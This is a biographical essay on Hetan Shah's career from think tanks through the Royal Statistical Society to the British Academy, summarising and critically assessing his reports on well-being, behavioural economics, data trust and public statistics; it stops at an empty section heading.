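# Hetan Shah: a career from think tanks to the British Academy

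## Education, think tanks and a first chief executive post, to 2011

Hetan Shah has been chief executive of the British Academy, which represents the humanities and social sciences in the UK, since 2020. Before that he led the Royal Statistical Society (RSS), the professional body for British statisticians, and he helped to found the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute that works to make data and AI serve people and society. His main posts are:

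- RSS: executive director from October 2011
- Ada Lovelace Institute: vice chair from 2018 to 2022
- British Academy: chief executive from February 2020, after an announcement in November 2019

Shah began his career in think tanks, which research policy questions and try to persuade politicians of their conclusions. The Royal Statistical Society (RSS) is a learned society, which brings together people in one discipline, publishes journals for them and argues for the discipline in public. The British Academy is a national academy, which elects eminent scholars as fellows and brings their expertise into public debate. It also funds research.

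Shah graduated from Oxford in philosophy, politics and economics in 1996 and then took a diploma at Nottingham Law School, according to Social Science Space's *RSS’s Hetan Shah Tapped to Head British Academy* (2019). He told Birkbeck, the University of London college where he enrolled next, that working in a law firm had left him "bored". He studied in the evenings for three years while working during the day. He earned a master's degree in contemporary history and politics in 2002 and a postgraduate certificate in economics in 2003, and moved into think tanks.

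Shah became director of the New Economics programme at the New Economics Foundation (NEF), a London charity founded in 1986 that promotes economic policy aimed at well-being and the environment. There he worked on whether people's choices are a good guide to what makes their lives go well, a question that conventional economists mostly set aside.

### The well-being manifesto

Shah and Nic Marks, who led well-being research at the New Economics Foundation, wrote the foundation's *A well-being manifesto for a flourishing society* (2004). It starts from the question of what politics would look like if promoting well-being were one of government's main aims.

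Shah and Marks divide well-being into three parts. Life satisfaction covers pleasure, enjoyment and contentment, and researchers usually measure it with a survey question. Personal development covers curiosity, autonomy, a sense of purpose and "flow", which is being so absorbed in an activity that one loses track of time. Social well-being means feeling that one belongs to a community and contributes to it. Shah and Marks keep the parts separate because people adapt to their conditions, so a satisfaction score can stay level while other things change. Their other reason is that personal development seems more closely tied to health, long life and resilience. They concede that most of the research concerned satisfaction, and that no standard measure of personal development existed yet.

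The best-known numbers in the manifesto come from American psychology. Genes and upbringing account for about 50 per cent of the variation in happiness between people, circumstances such as income, marital status and neighbourhood for 10 per cent, and outlook and activities for the remaining 40. Shah and Marks conclude that outlook and activities offer the most room for improvement, and that societies spend too much effort on circumstances.

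From there they go on to eight proposals:

1. Measure what matters, through national well-being accounts and local audits.
2. Create a well-being economy, with better-designed jobs, help into work for people on incapacity benefit, and a shift of taxes from labour to pollution.
3. Reclaim time, through a shorter maximum working week, flexible hours and more bank holidays.
4. Make flourishing the purpose of schools, with less weight on targets and more on sport, the arts and the study of a good life.
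5. Turn the health service towards prevention, mental health and treating patients as partners.
6. Invest in the first years of life, with parental leave that covers at least a child's first two years.
7. Discourage materialism, starting with a ban on commercial advertising aimed at children under eight.
8. Strengthen civil society, for example through a participation income for people who do voluntary or caring work.

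The numbers are somewhat at odds with the list. Parental leave, pollution taxes and job design are all changes in circumstances, the group given 10 per cent. Shah and Marks also write that unemployment, which is clearly a circumstance, has terrible effects on well-being. They answer that government cannot make anyone happy but can shape the conditions in which people choose their activities. That is reasonable, but it means their argument depends little on the percentages.

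In any case, these percentages are shares of *variation*, so a small share does not limit what a policy that changes everybody's circumstances could achieve. If everyone in a country earned exactly the same, income would explain none of the differences in happiness there, yet halving everyone's pay might still make the whole country miserable. Nicholas Brown and Julia Rohrer made similar criticisms in *Easy as (Happiness) Pie?* (2019). They added that the 40 per cent also includes measurement error and whatever nobody had measured, because researchers had calculated it by subtracting the other two estimates from 100. Kennon Sheldon and Sonja Lyubomirsky, two of the psychologists behind the original estimate, replied that many of these criticisms were right and that the effect of deliberate activity may be weaker than they had first believed. They still maintained that people can make themselves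 lastingly happier by what they do. The manifesto needs only this claim, which does not depend on the pie chart.

The claim about growth has been more contested. A chart in the New Economics Foundation manifesto shows British output nearly doubling between 1973 and 2002 while life satisfaction stays flat. Shah and Marks give two reasons: people get used to a higher income, and they compare themselves with others whose incomes are also rising. Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers challenged the general claim in 2008 using a larger set of countries. They found that richer countries reported higher well-being, with no income level at which the link stopped, and that well-being tended to rise as economies grew. Richard Easterlin, the economist whose work the manifesto draws on, and his colleagues replied in 2010 that this finding confused booms and slumps with long-run growth, and that the relationship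 vanished over ten years or more.

That dispute is about trends over time. The manifesto's case was already weak when comparing countries, since its own notes report a correlation of 0.49 between national income and happiness, enough for income to explain about a quarter of the differences. It also reports that the very rich are a little happier than the moderately well off. The flat line for Britain is still a puzzle, but the claim that money stops bringing happiness once basic needs are met is too strong.

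Official statistics moved towards the first proposal. In November 2010 the prime minister, David Cameron, asked the Office for National Statistics to measure national well-being, and from 2011 its surveys included four questions, on life satisfaction, whether people find what they do worthwhile, and happiness and anxiety the day before. NEF had been early in asking for this, but it was far from alone. A French government commission under the economist Joseph Stiglitz had made a similar case in 2009, and no evidence links the British decision to the manifesto in particular.

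### Cutting the working week

In their third proposal, Shah and Marks wanted the UK to end individual opt-outs from the EU's 48-hour limit on the working week and then lower the limit in stages to 35 hours. They thought this possible within around 15 years at the living standards of the time.

For a worker to produce the same amount in 35 hours as in 48, output per hour has to rise by a factor of 48/35, or about 1.37. Over 15 years, that requires compound growth of roughly 2.1 per cent a year. The New Economics Foundation manifesto assumes 2 per cent, at which the change would take just under 16 years, so its headline claim is about right. The detailed text also suggests cutting the limit by an hour each year, which would take only 13 years and require growth of about 2.5 per cent a year.

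A second calculation in the manifesto concerns average hours rather than the limit. Citing the Australian economist Clive Hamilton, Shah and Marks write that with 2 per cent productivity growth Britain could work an average of 30 hours within a decade. This is about right, since ten years of such growth would bring the average at the time down from 37.3 hours to 30.6. The growth needed to reach 35 hours without loss depends on how long someone already works. Someone on the average week needs only about 0.4 per cent a year, while someone at the 48-hour limit needs the full 2.1 per cent. Men with children at home were close to the limit, at 46.9 hours. Anyone working more than 48 hours would lose the excess as soon as the opt-outs ended, with no productivity gain to make up for it. Shah and Marks saw the difficulty for poor people who work long hours to get by, and proposed to meet it with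 redistribution.

"Constant living standards" means no real rise in weekly pay for 15 years, with employers passing on every productivity gain as shorter hours. A shrinking workforce would reduce the gains, which is why the manifesto pairs the policy with managed migration, pension reform and help for people on incapacity benefit. The policy also depends on productivity growing by 2 per cent a year. British productivity grew far more slowly than that after the 2008 financial crisis. At half a per cent a year, 15 years of growth would cut a 48-hour week only to about 44 and a half hours.

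Shah and Marks give two reasons for legislating to shorten working hours instead of leaving workers to bargain for them. An economist would normally say that workers who wanted shorter hours would bargain for them, and that their choices reveal what they prefer. Shah and Marks reply first that people misjudge what income will do for them. In American research that followed people over several years, most thought that 20 per cent more income would make them happier, but those who later got it were no happier. Their second reason is that nobody wants to look less committed than colleagues or fall behind the neighbours, so a person who would welcome shorter hours for everyone may not ask for them alone. This second argument is stronger because it holds even if people know what they want.

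### Seven principles for policymakers

The following year Shah criticised economic theory more directly in *Behavioural Economics* (2005), a NEF briefing written with Emma Dawnay. It summarises research in economics and psychology as seven principles that conflict with the textbook picture of a rational person pursuing self-interest. A blog post, *Behavioural economics* (2010), lists them. People copy others and like their approval. They find habits hard to break, even when they want to. They want to do the right thing, and payment can undermine that motive; a host, for example, would soon stop inviting friends who insisted on paying for dinner. They try to act in line with their values and commitments. They hate losses and cling to what they regard as theirs. They are bad at computation, give too much weight to recent events and too little to distant ones, and react to how a problem is presented.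 Last, they need to feel involved and effective before they change, so information and incentives may not be enough.

Pension saving shows how such principles can become policy. *Behavioural Economics and Policymaking* (Lunn, 2012), a study of the first governments to use the field, describes how some American firms stopped asking employees to join a retirement plan and enrolled them automatically, leaving them free to opt out. Participation roughly doubled, rising by more than 40 percentage points. A later scheme asked workers to commit in advance to saving part of their future pay rises. This avoids two of the weaknesses in Dawnay and Shah's list, because saving part of a future rise does not feel like a loss and the sacrifice is some way off. In one firm, the average saving rate rose from 3.5 per cent of salary to 13.6 per cent in under four years.

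Automatic pension enrolment rests on the same assumption that Shah and Marks had made about working hours, that what people do before the policy changes is not what they really prefer. Unlike a 35-hour limit, though, it lets employees who disagree opt out.

The briefing was an early example of its kind, published well before the UK government had a team for this sort of work. Government researchers were surveying the field by July 2008, when Darnton's *GSR Behaviour Change Knowledge Review* (2008) gave behavioural economics its own section. By 2010 the Cabinet Office had its Behavioural Insights Team, or "Nudge Unit", and was running trials. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Fixing the holes in economics* (2025) traces the unit's creation partly to Gus O'Donnell, then Britain's most senior civil servant, who concluded from the 2008 crisis that economic models needed an overhaul. That account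 does not include Dawnay and Shah, so it gives no evidence that their briefing led to the unit. *Behaviour Change* (2009), a New Zealand article on environmental policy, does cite the briefing on loss aversion, alongside the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky.

Lunn places Dawnay and Shah's list among several attempts to turn the research into a digestible set of principles, and doubts the approach. Researchers know that defaults work but do not agree on why. Employees who keep a default may be procrastinating, taking it as advice or preferring things as they are. A list written for general policymakers cannot settle that question, and it dates quickly in a young science. Lunn would rather governments trained their economists in the new methods and tested each policy before adopting it. Dawnay and Shah's list supports the case for testing, because it gives a minister reasons to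 expect a payment either to change behaviour or to backfire, and only a trial can show which will happen.

### Compass and the case against New Labour

By 2006 Shah was policy director of Compass, a pressure group of the democratic left that wanted the Labour Party to change direction. After the 2005 election Compass began a "Programme for Renewal" in three short books. Shah edited the first, *The Good Society*, with Jonathan Rutherford. It set out the kind of society Compass wanted and proposed ways to promote equality. The second dealt with the economy such a society would need, and the third with democracy and the public realm.

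Shah edited the second book, *A New Political Economy* (Shah and McIvor, 2006), with Martin McIvor, a policy researcher who chaired the working group behind it. It starts from the claim that a decade of British growth rested on mass indebtedness, and that the country was on a "low road" of weak investment and poor skills. It criticises governments for freeing markets first and dealing with the damage afterwards, which it calls vastly inefficient, and argues for designing the economy from the outset around quality of life, social justice and environmental sustainability. The chapters on working life, care and sustainability continue themes from the well-being manifesto, but the book goes well beyond it in covering housing and land reform, monetary and fiscal policy, Europe and globalisation.

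It is hard to say how much of this was Shah's own view. The working group had 38 members, among them the sociologist Colin Crouch, the trade unionist Frances O'Grady and the journalist Larry Elliott, and the book carries a notice that no member necessarily agreed with every conclusion. The sharpest passages are in Neal Lawson's foreword. Lawson credits New Labour with economic stability, the minimum wage and tax credits, but accuses it of making society the servant of the market. He also responds to Tony Blair's argument that globalisation leaves governments little choice because firms will move to wherever the rules are lightest. Lawson answers that people make markets and set their rules, and that good regulation is like the brakes on a car, which allow it to go faster.

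The comparison, though neat, does not settle which regulations work as brakes and which only add weight. Compass acknowledged this when it called its policy strategies "not yet systematically formed". The book's diagnosis has lasted better than its programme. Its warning about household debt and systemic risk came two years before the financial crisis.

### Think Global

By June 2008 Shah was in his first chief executive post, at the Development Education Association (DEA). The DEA was a charity with a national network of member organisations, and it promoted what it called global learning. That month the prime minister, Gordon Brown, wrote the foreword and Shah wrote the introduction to the DEA's *Global Matters* (2008), a booklet of case studies from education.

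A month later, *Questioning Education* (Young and Shah, 2008) made the fuller argument. It defined global learning as education that fosters critical and creative thinking, openness to difference, an understanding of global issues and power, and "optimism and action for a better world". It called for every subject to be taught in a global context, rather than for an extra hour in the timetable. This meant changing how teachers train and giving them more freedom to design lessons. It also warned schools against a "steel bands, saris and samosas" version of diversity, and against fundraising and school links that reinforce stereotypes about poor countries.

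Their main evidence was a survey of 1,955 pupils aged 11 to 16 in 82 English state schools, which the polling firm Ipsos MORI carried out for the DEA in early 2008. One in five had not discussed world news at school that year. Among pupils who had looked at world news from different points of view in class, 72 per cent said they tried to make the world a better place, compared with 49 per cent of those who had not. The first group was also more likely to think it was a good idea for people of different backgrounds to live in the same country (66 per cent compared with 49 per cent).

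Young and Shah take this as proof that global learning has "a powerful impact", but a single survey cannot show that, because pupils who already care about the world may be more likely to remember such a lesson or to go to a school that offers it. The make-up of a school could matter too, as 76 per cent of Black pupils and 66 per cent of Asian pupils favoured living together with people of different backgrounds, compared with 47 per cent of White pupils. The same doubt applies to the DEA's conclusion from a survey of the general public, which TABLE summarised, that learning about global issues halved the share of people who thought personal action on climate change was pointless.

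Young and Shah say that schools should not focus just on instilling values or good habits such as recycling, but their definition includes a commitment to action, and they count pupils' wish to improve the world as a success. A pupil who thought critically about a campaign and decided not to join it would therefore do well on critical thinking but badly on commitment to action. Shah returned to the subject with Kate Brown in *Critical thinking in the context of global learning* (2009), which is listed in the Digital Education Resource Archive.

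The charity had become Think Global by February 2011, when Shah said in *Teach the world* (2011), an article in Leader, a magazine for school leaders, that the new name "better reflects our work". Much of that work was practical. The charity's website guided teachers to more than 1,000 books, films and other resources, and in the previous year it had sent schools 110,000 wallplanners marked with global dates. It was working with exam boards on their qualifications. It had drawn up guidelines with a group of charities for including some education in school fundraising, and 12 of the largest, including Oxfam and the British Red Cross, had signed them.

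Shah left for the RSS that autumn, and Tom Franklin of the Ramblers' Association was to replace him in January. The University of Bath's *Rambling locally* (2011), a blog post on the handover, describes Shah as having moved "on (and up)" and raises the question of how likely the move would have seemed a year earlier. Shah later said in Statistics Views' *I was attracted to an organisation that cares about data and evidence* that he was drawn to the society because he was interested in how governments use evidence to make decisions, and because its founders had wanted to use data to help solve the problems of their day.

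## The Royal Statistical Society, 2011 to 2020

The Royal Statistical Society was founded in 1834. Its fellows elect a president for a two-year term, and the society employs an executive director to run its staff, finances and premises. According to the society's *Report and financial statements* for 2019, the president and vice presidents have the formal authority to speak for the society and to take urgent decisions between council meetings. The permanent staff is small, so the society relies heavily on volunteers for its committees and working groups. Shah was executive director for more than eight years, outlasting several presidents, and often spoke for the society himself in the press and before parliamentary committees.

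Shah was not a statistician by training and had come to the job through his interest in public policy. In his 2015 interview with Statistics Views, he urged statisticians to take a larger part in the debate about "Big Data", which he called a "mood term" for how ubiquitous data had become. Computer scientists had led that debate, and he thought they had focused more on the size of datasets than on how to analyse them.

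The society launched getstats, a campaign to make the public more comfortable with numbers, in October 2010, before Shah arrived. Under Shah it also published a list of demands on government, commissioned opinion polls and lobbied on particular rules. The society's *Annual Review 2018* (2018) credits this lobbying with two changes that year: the government made clear that its restrictions on public comment before elections do not bind independent academics, and the Greater London Authority agreed to adopt the official code of practice for statistics. The society also helped set up the Ada Lovelace Institute.

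### The Data Manifesto

Shah named the Data Manifesto as one of the two highlights of his first years, because it put everything the society believed in one place and let it respond quickly when an issue came up. The Royal Statistical Society's *The Data Manifesto* (2014) makes ten demands:

1. Publish the data and evidence behind each new policy, and evaluate policies over the long term.
2. Share more data between departments for statistics and research, with privacy safeguards from the start.
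3. Train politicians, officials and other public servants in basic data handling.
4. End "pre-release access", which lets some people in government see statistics before the public, and give the Information Commissioner more money and power.
5. Publish better local data.
6. Encourage companies to share data with researchers, and hold private schools and hospitals to public-sector standards of openness.
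7. Spend more on research and development, which stood at 1.7 per cent of GDP in 2012 against an average of 2.9 per cent in comparable countries.
8. Open up government data, starting with addresses and maps.
9. Fund the Office for National Statistics properly.
10. Teach data skills from primary school to university.

The society published its Data Manifesto in September 2014, eight months before the general election of May 2015. Sources differ on the date partly because there are several versions. The society's *RSS publishes its new Data Manifesto* records an update in 2016 and a reissue in 2019. Its *Our asks of government* introduces the manifesto as a 2014 document but then lists the ten demands of 2019. Six of the original headings remain in that list. The newer ones include involving the public in decisions about data, countering misinformation without undermining free speech, and keeping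 regulation up to date with technologies such as facial recognition.

The society's demand on pre-release access had the clearest result. A minister who sees a bad figure a day early can have a favourable account of it ready when journalists first read it. The Office for National Statistics ended the practice for its own figures in 2017, and the next year the society won a trade award for what it called its successful work on the "abolishment" of pre-release access. That description was too strong, since in October 2018 Shah was still urging the Department for Education to end the practice.

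### Public misperceptions and the data trust deficit

His other highlight was "Perils of Perception", a survey that Ipsos MORI carried out for the society and King's College London in June 2013. The pollsters asked 1,015 people aged 16 to 75 to estimate facts about British society and compared their answers with official figures. On average, people thought £24 of every £100 spent on benefits went on fraudulent claims, about 34 times the official estimate of 70p.

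In Ipsos' *Perceptions are not reality*, Shah asked how anyone could develop good policy when perceptions were so far from the evidence. He wanted politicians to stop spinning numbers, the media to stop using them for sensation, and schools to teach statistical literacy better. Bobby Duffy of Ipsos MORI was more cautious, pointing out that people may overestimate a problem *because* they worry about it, in which case correcting the number may not remove the worry. Some respondents may also have counted any claim they thought undeserved as fraud, which official statisticians do not do.

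The Independent's story about the survey was the paper's fourth most tweeted of the year, according to Statistics Views. In it, The Independent called the research a phone survey, though Ipsos MORI had done it online.

In a second project, in 2014, Ipsos MORI again surveyed people online, this time about trust. It asked 2,019 British adults aged 16 to 75 to rate institutions from 0 to 10, first for trust in general and then for trust to use their data appropriately, and counted scores of 8 to 10 as high trust. Ipsos' *New research finds data trust deficit with lessons for policymakers* reports that 41 per cent had high trust in their GP to use data appropriately and 36 per cent in the NHS, but only 4 to 7 per cent in the media and in internet, telecommunications and insurance companies.

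People trusted nearly every institution less with their data than they did in general, a gap known as the "data trust deficit". Ipsos MORI's *Public attitudes to the use and sharing of their data* (2014) charts the size of the gap for each institution.

| Institution | High trust in general | High trust with data |
|---|---|---|
| GP surgery | 49% | 41% |
| NHS | 41% | 36% |
| Academic researchers and universities | 37% | 25% |
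| Online retailers | 30% | 13% |
| Charities | 27% | 15% |
| Internet companies | 14% | 6% |
| British government | 10% | 13% |

The government was the exception, but 46 per cent still gave it a low score for its use of data. Charities and universities had large deficits despite their good general reputations, so a well-liked institution could not assume that people would willingly hand over their records.

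The society's main interest was in data sharing within government, which the manifesto called for two months later. In a follow-up survey of 1,000 people, 44 per cent thought the risks to privacy and security outweighed the benefits, and 33 per cent wanted to share all the data possible. When told the data would be anonymous, 55 per cent favoured sharing and 28 per cent opposed it. A right to opt out also raised support, to 52 per cent. Shah concluded that policymakers had to be clear about the benefits and show how they would protect privacy.

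The shift comes partly from the wording. Ipsos MORI attached the safeguard only to the statement in favour, which supported sharing "as long as" the data is anonymous. People can agree with that and still doubt that a department would keep its promise. Opting out also posed a problem for the society. If patients who withdraw their records differ from those who stay, the remaining data can mislead researchers. The manifesto warns of "poorer analysis" if people opt out when they have nothing to fear, yet the poll suggested that the right to leave helped make sharing acceptable. The society's answer was to make safeguards so good that few people would want to opt out.

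### Statistics of the Year, ambassadors and volunteers

Shah decided early that the society should not check facts itself. Full Fact and Channel 4's FactCheck already did that daily, and the UK Statistics Authority, the official watchdog, reprimanded politicians. The society gave an award for good statistical journalism, which he thought would build pride in the profession "as opposed to just rapping people on the knuckles". About a hundred journalists entered in 2014.

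Statistics of the Year, which began in 2017, took the same approach with the general public. The Irish Times' *Americans more likely to be killed by lawnmowers than foreign terrorists* explains that the society modelled it on the Oxford dictionary's Word of the Year and took nominations from members, staff and the public. The first British winner was 0.1 per cent, the share of the country's land that is densely built on. The international winner was 69, the average number of Americans killed each year by lawnmowers, compared with two killed by immigrant jihadist terrorists. Kim Kardashian had tweeted the comparison in response to President Trump's proposed migrant ban. According to the BBC's *Kim Kardashian's tweet on lawnmower deaths is awarded stat of the year* (2017), the society praised it for highlighting "misunderstandings of risk".

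Fenton and Neil (2018), in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?*, objected that the figures did the exact opposite. They have a good case. Lawnmower deaths come one at a time and vary little from year to year, while a single terrorist attack can kill thousands. The September 2001 attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, more than lawnmowers kill in 40 years, so the average for terrorism depends heavily on which years are included. An average taken over a quiet period describes that period fairly but is a poor guide to what might happen next. The statistic was an awkward first choice for a prize meant to improve public understanding of risk, even if it got the attention the society wanted.

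From 2014 the Royal Statistical Society's Statistical Ambassadors scheme trained early-career statisticians from universities, business and government to explain statistics in public. The society gave them two days of media training, then passed them requests from journalists and event organisers. It recruited 31 ambassadors, in 2014, 2016 and 2018. *The RSS Statistical Ambassador Programme*, a set of society slides by one ambassador, shows how uneven the work was. In one case, staff at a television show rang at 4pm wanting an analysis of cosmetics claims by 10pm, and nothing came of it.

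The National Lottery's change from 49 balls to 59 also drew little interest at first. It cut the chance of matching all six numbers to win the jackpot from about one in 14 million to one in 45 million, which made rollovers more likely. Once the prize had rolled over to its maximum, the ambassador appeared on BBC Breakfast and every national newspaper covered the story.

The society's volunteer scheme, Statisticians for Society, offers free help to charities with an income below £1 million. It began in 2014 by sending members to two partner organisations, DataKind and Statistics Without Borders. The society's *Data for good* describes how the scheme then started matching volunteers to charities itself, with money from the Big Lottery Fund. A volunteer might design a questionnaire or look for trends in a charity's records, usually working from home for between a day or two and a couple of weeks.

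By late 2018 the society had matched 24 organisations, and a year later 47, according to a notice to members in the Royal Statistical Society's *Annual Review 2019* (2019). A lottery grant of £396,000 then secured the scheme for five more years. The Royal Statistical Society's *Celebrating Pro Bono Week 2021* (2021) reports that 85 organisations had been matched by October 2021, but only 52 projects had been completed. The scheme has now supported more than 200 organisations and is one of the more lasting legacies of these years.

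### Statisticians in government and the 2018 dispute

Shah also wanted statisticians to have more power inside government. He told Brecknell (2013), in *Statisticians should be given seats on boards, says Shah*, that in the 1970s a department's most senior statistician tended to sit on its board or at that level, but that this was probably no longer true and economists may have taken their place. He hoped statisticians would return to board level, because departments were producing and publishing ever more data and needed people who could analyse it rigorously. A professional body has an interest in seeing its members promoted, but a dispute five years later gave his argument some support.

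On 8 October 2018 Sir David Norgrove, chair of the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to the education secretary, Damian Hinds. Norgrove (2018) raised "serious concerns" about the Department for Education's use of statistics and noted that the authority had written to it publicly four times in the past year. Whittaker, in *Watchdog chief writes to Hinds with ‘significant concerns’*, sets out the three complaints:

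- **Reading:** the schools minister, Nick Gibb, had written that England "leapfrogged" from 19th to 8th in an international ranking the previous year. The new figures showed a rise from 10th in 2011 to 8th in 2016.
- **Funding:** the department had compared British spending with other countries' using totals that included much besides state schools. It had also tweeted a chart with a shortened axis, which exaggerated the growth in spending, and had not adjusted for the number of pupils.
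- **School quality:** ministers said that 1.9 million more children were in good or outstanding schools than in 2010. This was accurate as far as it went, but pupil numbers had grown, the inspection system had changed, and some of the inspections were many years old.

Shah backed the watchdog and said that, in regulators' language, its criticism was "turning it up to 11". In *The DfE’s repeated misuse of statistics is embarrassing*, he blamed ministers' special advisers, who he thought were stretching the numbers in press releases and excluding statisticians. His evidence was Norgrove's request that the department involve its analysts closely in its communications. That request suggests that analysts had too little say, but it does not show who wrote the misleading claims.

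Shah proposed that the department rein in its advisers and end pre-release access. Ending pre-release access does not fit the case well, because the reading results had been public since the previous year and the other claims also drew on published figures. A statistician with the authority to stop a misleading press release would have helped more. The department already had a chief statistician, so the important factor was how much authority that person had over the press office. Shah had argued something close to this in 2013.

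The government gave two different replies. Slater (2018), the department's top official, conceded in *DFE use of statistics* that "We need to improve our performance". He accepted that the reading claim should have made clear that it covered 2006 to 2016, and that funding comparisons should separate schools from education as a whole. Hinds admitted only that the reading claim "could have been clearer" and defended the other two.

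Eleven days later Hinds (2018) again defended the figure on school quality, in a letter to Angela Rayner, his Labour opponent. He wrote that the share of children in schools rated good or outstanding had risen from 66 per cent in 2010 to 86 per cent in March 2018. This was a better statistic than the 1.9 million because it accounts for growth in pupil numbers, but it cannot establish how much schools had improved, because inspection had changed and some judgements were old.

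### Poverty, economic justice and a grant-making trust

Outside the society, Shah kept up his earlier interest in economic fairness as a member of the Social Metrics Commission, an independent group led by the Conservative peer Philippa Stroud that published a new measure of poverty in 2018. Under the most widely used measure, people are poor if their household income, adjusted for family size, is below 60 per cent of the median. The commission tried to measure what a family has available to spend. It added easily accessible savings to income and subtracted unavoidable costs, including housing, childcare and the extra costs of disability. It then set the poverty line at 55 per cent of the median for this new total.

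If two families of the same size each have £400 a week after tax and rent and no savings, but one has to spend £100 of it on childcare, a poverty line based on income alone treats them alike. The commission would count the family paying for childcare as having £300. Under its measure, a pensioner with a low income but large savings might no longer count as poor.

In May 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions said it would develop experimental statistics based on this work. When the British Academy (2019) announced Shah's appointment that November, it described the measures as "in the process of being taken up by government". The pandemic interrupted the process, and the department did not publish its first figures until January 2024, as statistics still in development alongside the existing measures.

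Shah also sat on the Commission on Economic Justice, which the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a centre-left think tank, ran from 2016 to 2018. Other members included Frances O'Grady, who had been in the Compass working group with Shah, and Justin Welby, then Archbishop of Canterbury. In its final report, *Prosperity and Justice*, the commission called for economic reform on the scale of the 1940s and the 1980s, including a higher minimum wage, a national investment bank and workers on company boards. Much of this resembled proposals in the Compass books.

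He was a trustee of the Friends Provident Foundation by 2015 and chaired it from 2016 to 2020. IPPR's profile from those years, *Hetan Shah*, describes the foundation as a grant-making trust that seeks a fairer economy.

### Membership and income

Most of the praise for Shah's record comes from the two organisations that employed him. Deborah Ashby, the society's president when he left, compared him to a conductor who made the whole "more than the sum of its parts". The British Academy credited him with transforming the society's reputation and raising its income from journals, training and sponsorship.

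Membership grew from 8,740 at the end of 2016 to 10,152 at the end of 2019, but nearly four-fifths of the increase after 2017 came from the student and teacher categories. The number of paying members fell from 6,166 to 6,126 in Shah's last full year.

The accounts for that year partly support the claim about income. Journal income rose from £867,000 to £913,000, and sponsors and exhibitors at the annual conference paid a record amount. But total income fell from £3.04 million to £2.90 million, mainly because the society had earned £127,000 in 2018 from developing courses for one publisher. Without that contract, its commercial income, most of it from training, would have risen slightly. Free reserves fell from £2.34 million to about £1.9 million as the society paid for a new membership database and refurbished its building. They were still within the trustees' target range when Shah moved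 to the British Academy.

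## The British Academy and other public posts, since 2020

Shah became the tenth chief executive of the British Academy in February 2020. The academy has held a royal charter since 1902, and its fellowship now includes more than 1,800 scholars in Britain and abroad. The fellows elect a council of trustees, which decides strategy, policy and finance, while the chief executive and senior managers run the organisation from day to day. Fellows also assess grant applications and lead many of the academy's reports, so much of the academy's work since 2020 is not Shah's own.

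The British Academy's money comes mainly from the government. According to its *Annual Report of the Trustees and Financial Statements 2025* (2026), the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology provided £55.7 million of its £68.1 million income in 2025-26, or 82 per cent. The department had given £95.2 million the year before, and most of the drop came from one international research fund, whose grants to the academy fell from £33.5 million to £2.9 million. The academy's awards to researchers fell in turn from £85.3 million to £45.8 million, so a change in a single government programme can greatly reduce what it gives out.

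Research Professional News reported that Shah's predecessor, Alun Evans, resigned in April 2019 "following allegations of breaches of the organisation's harassment and bullying policy". Robin Jackson, who had been chief executive until 2015, returned to lead the academy until Shah took over.

Some people also doubted how much the academy mattered. Shortly before Shah started, David Walker called it the "neglected and softly spoken twin" of the Royal Society, the national academy for the sciences, and asked whether Shah could give it more clout. Evans had admitted that too many people still asked what the academy was for. When the British Academy announced his appointment, Shah said he wanted it to be "a hub for curious minds" and to inform national debate on the big issues of the day.

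### The case for human insight in government

Shah argued for the academy's subjects, the humanities and social sciences, in *Nature* in January 2020, a few weeks before he joined the academy. *Global problems need social science* (2020), in Chimica Oggi-Chemistry Today, reprints most of the article. Dominic Cummings, then a senior adviser to the prime minister, had advertised on his blog for data scientists, mathematicians and physicists to work at the centre of government. Shah agreed that data could greatly improve policy, but worried that Cummings was putting science and technology ahead of those subjects.

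Shah mainly argues that a technical solution helps only if people take it up, which depends on their beliefs, habits and relationships. During the West African Ebola epidemic, families were catching the virus at traditional burials. Anthropologists including Melissa Leach proposed replacing the riskiest rituals with safer ones instead of trying to abolish them, and Shah says this work was important in curbing the epidemic. He makes a similar point about measles, which had returned mainly because parents hesitated over an existing vaccine. He adds that data scientists can mislead a government if they do not understand which data are missing.

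Shah's Ebola and measles examples are good because in both, officials already knew what they wanted people to do, but people had reasons not to do it. His case for the humanities is weaker because he suggests that tackling climate change will probably require new narratives from literature, philosophy and even theology, but gives no example of such a narrative changing what people did. His main example of social science inside government is the Behavioural Insights Team, which relies on randomised trials and is probably the kind of social science that recruiters of data scientists are least likely to overlook.

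Shah also recommended histories of policy and policy fellowships, which bring outside researchers into contact with officials. The academy now offers both. In 2025-26 it began a history of energy policy and awarded 11 Innovation Fellowships, some in partnership with government departments.

### The review of the pandemic's long-term effects

The pandemic struck within weeks of Shah's arrival at the British Academy. In *Why following the science won't be enough to build a better future*, Shah (2020) called it Britain's biggest policy challenge since the Second World War and argued that a fair recovery would need the humanities and social sciences.

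In September 2020 Sir Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser, asked the British Academy what the long-term effects of COVID-19 on society would be. Dominic Abrams, a social psychologist at the University of Kent, led the review. The academy's *Shaping the COVID decade* reports that more than 60 organisations and individuals answered the call for evidence. The review team also went through hundreds of existing studies and tested its conclusions in six workshops and roundtables.

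The academy published two reports, one on the evidence and one on policy, on 23 March 2021, a year after the first lockdown began. The British Academy's *Social costs of the pandemic will be felt for a decade* (2021) summarises the main findings:

- Trust in the national government was low and unstable, which made it harder to get people to act together.
- Places were growing further apart in health, poverty and economic prospects.
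- Mental health and relationships were suffering, with effects that varied by age, gender, ethnicity and deprivation.
- Local community organisations had become more important, but the capacity to support them was under severe strain.
- Pupils and students had lost education that they would probably never recover.

The policy report proposes seven goals: a new balance between central and local government, better sharing of data, digital access for everyone, towns that can adapt, more flexible education and training, stronger community organisations, and a common purpose among government, business and charities. Under the second goal, public bodies would share data with one another by default, which the Royal Statistical Society had also pressed for under Shah. In his own statement, Shah most emphasised community organisations in deprived areas and support for children and young people.

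Abrams and his colleagues acknowledged that the pandemic had worsened existing inequalities. This makes their forecast of a "COVID decade" hard to test, since regional gaps and distrust of government might have grown anyway. The goals are also very broad. Few people oppose better data or stronger communities, and the hard choices are how much to spend and which powers Whitehall should give up. The report gives example policies for each goal but leaves most of those choices to ministers.

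The academy began a new phase of the work in 2025-26, on recovery and preparing for future pandemics. In March 2026 the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published the British Academy's *Shaping the Covid Decade* (2021) as evidence in Module 10, its investigation of the pandemic's impact on society. The review was still in use five years later, though this does not show that any minister changed a policy because of it.

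### Early-career researchers and refugees from Ukraine

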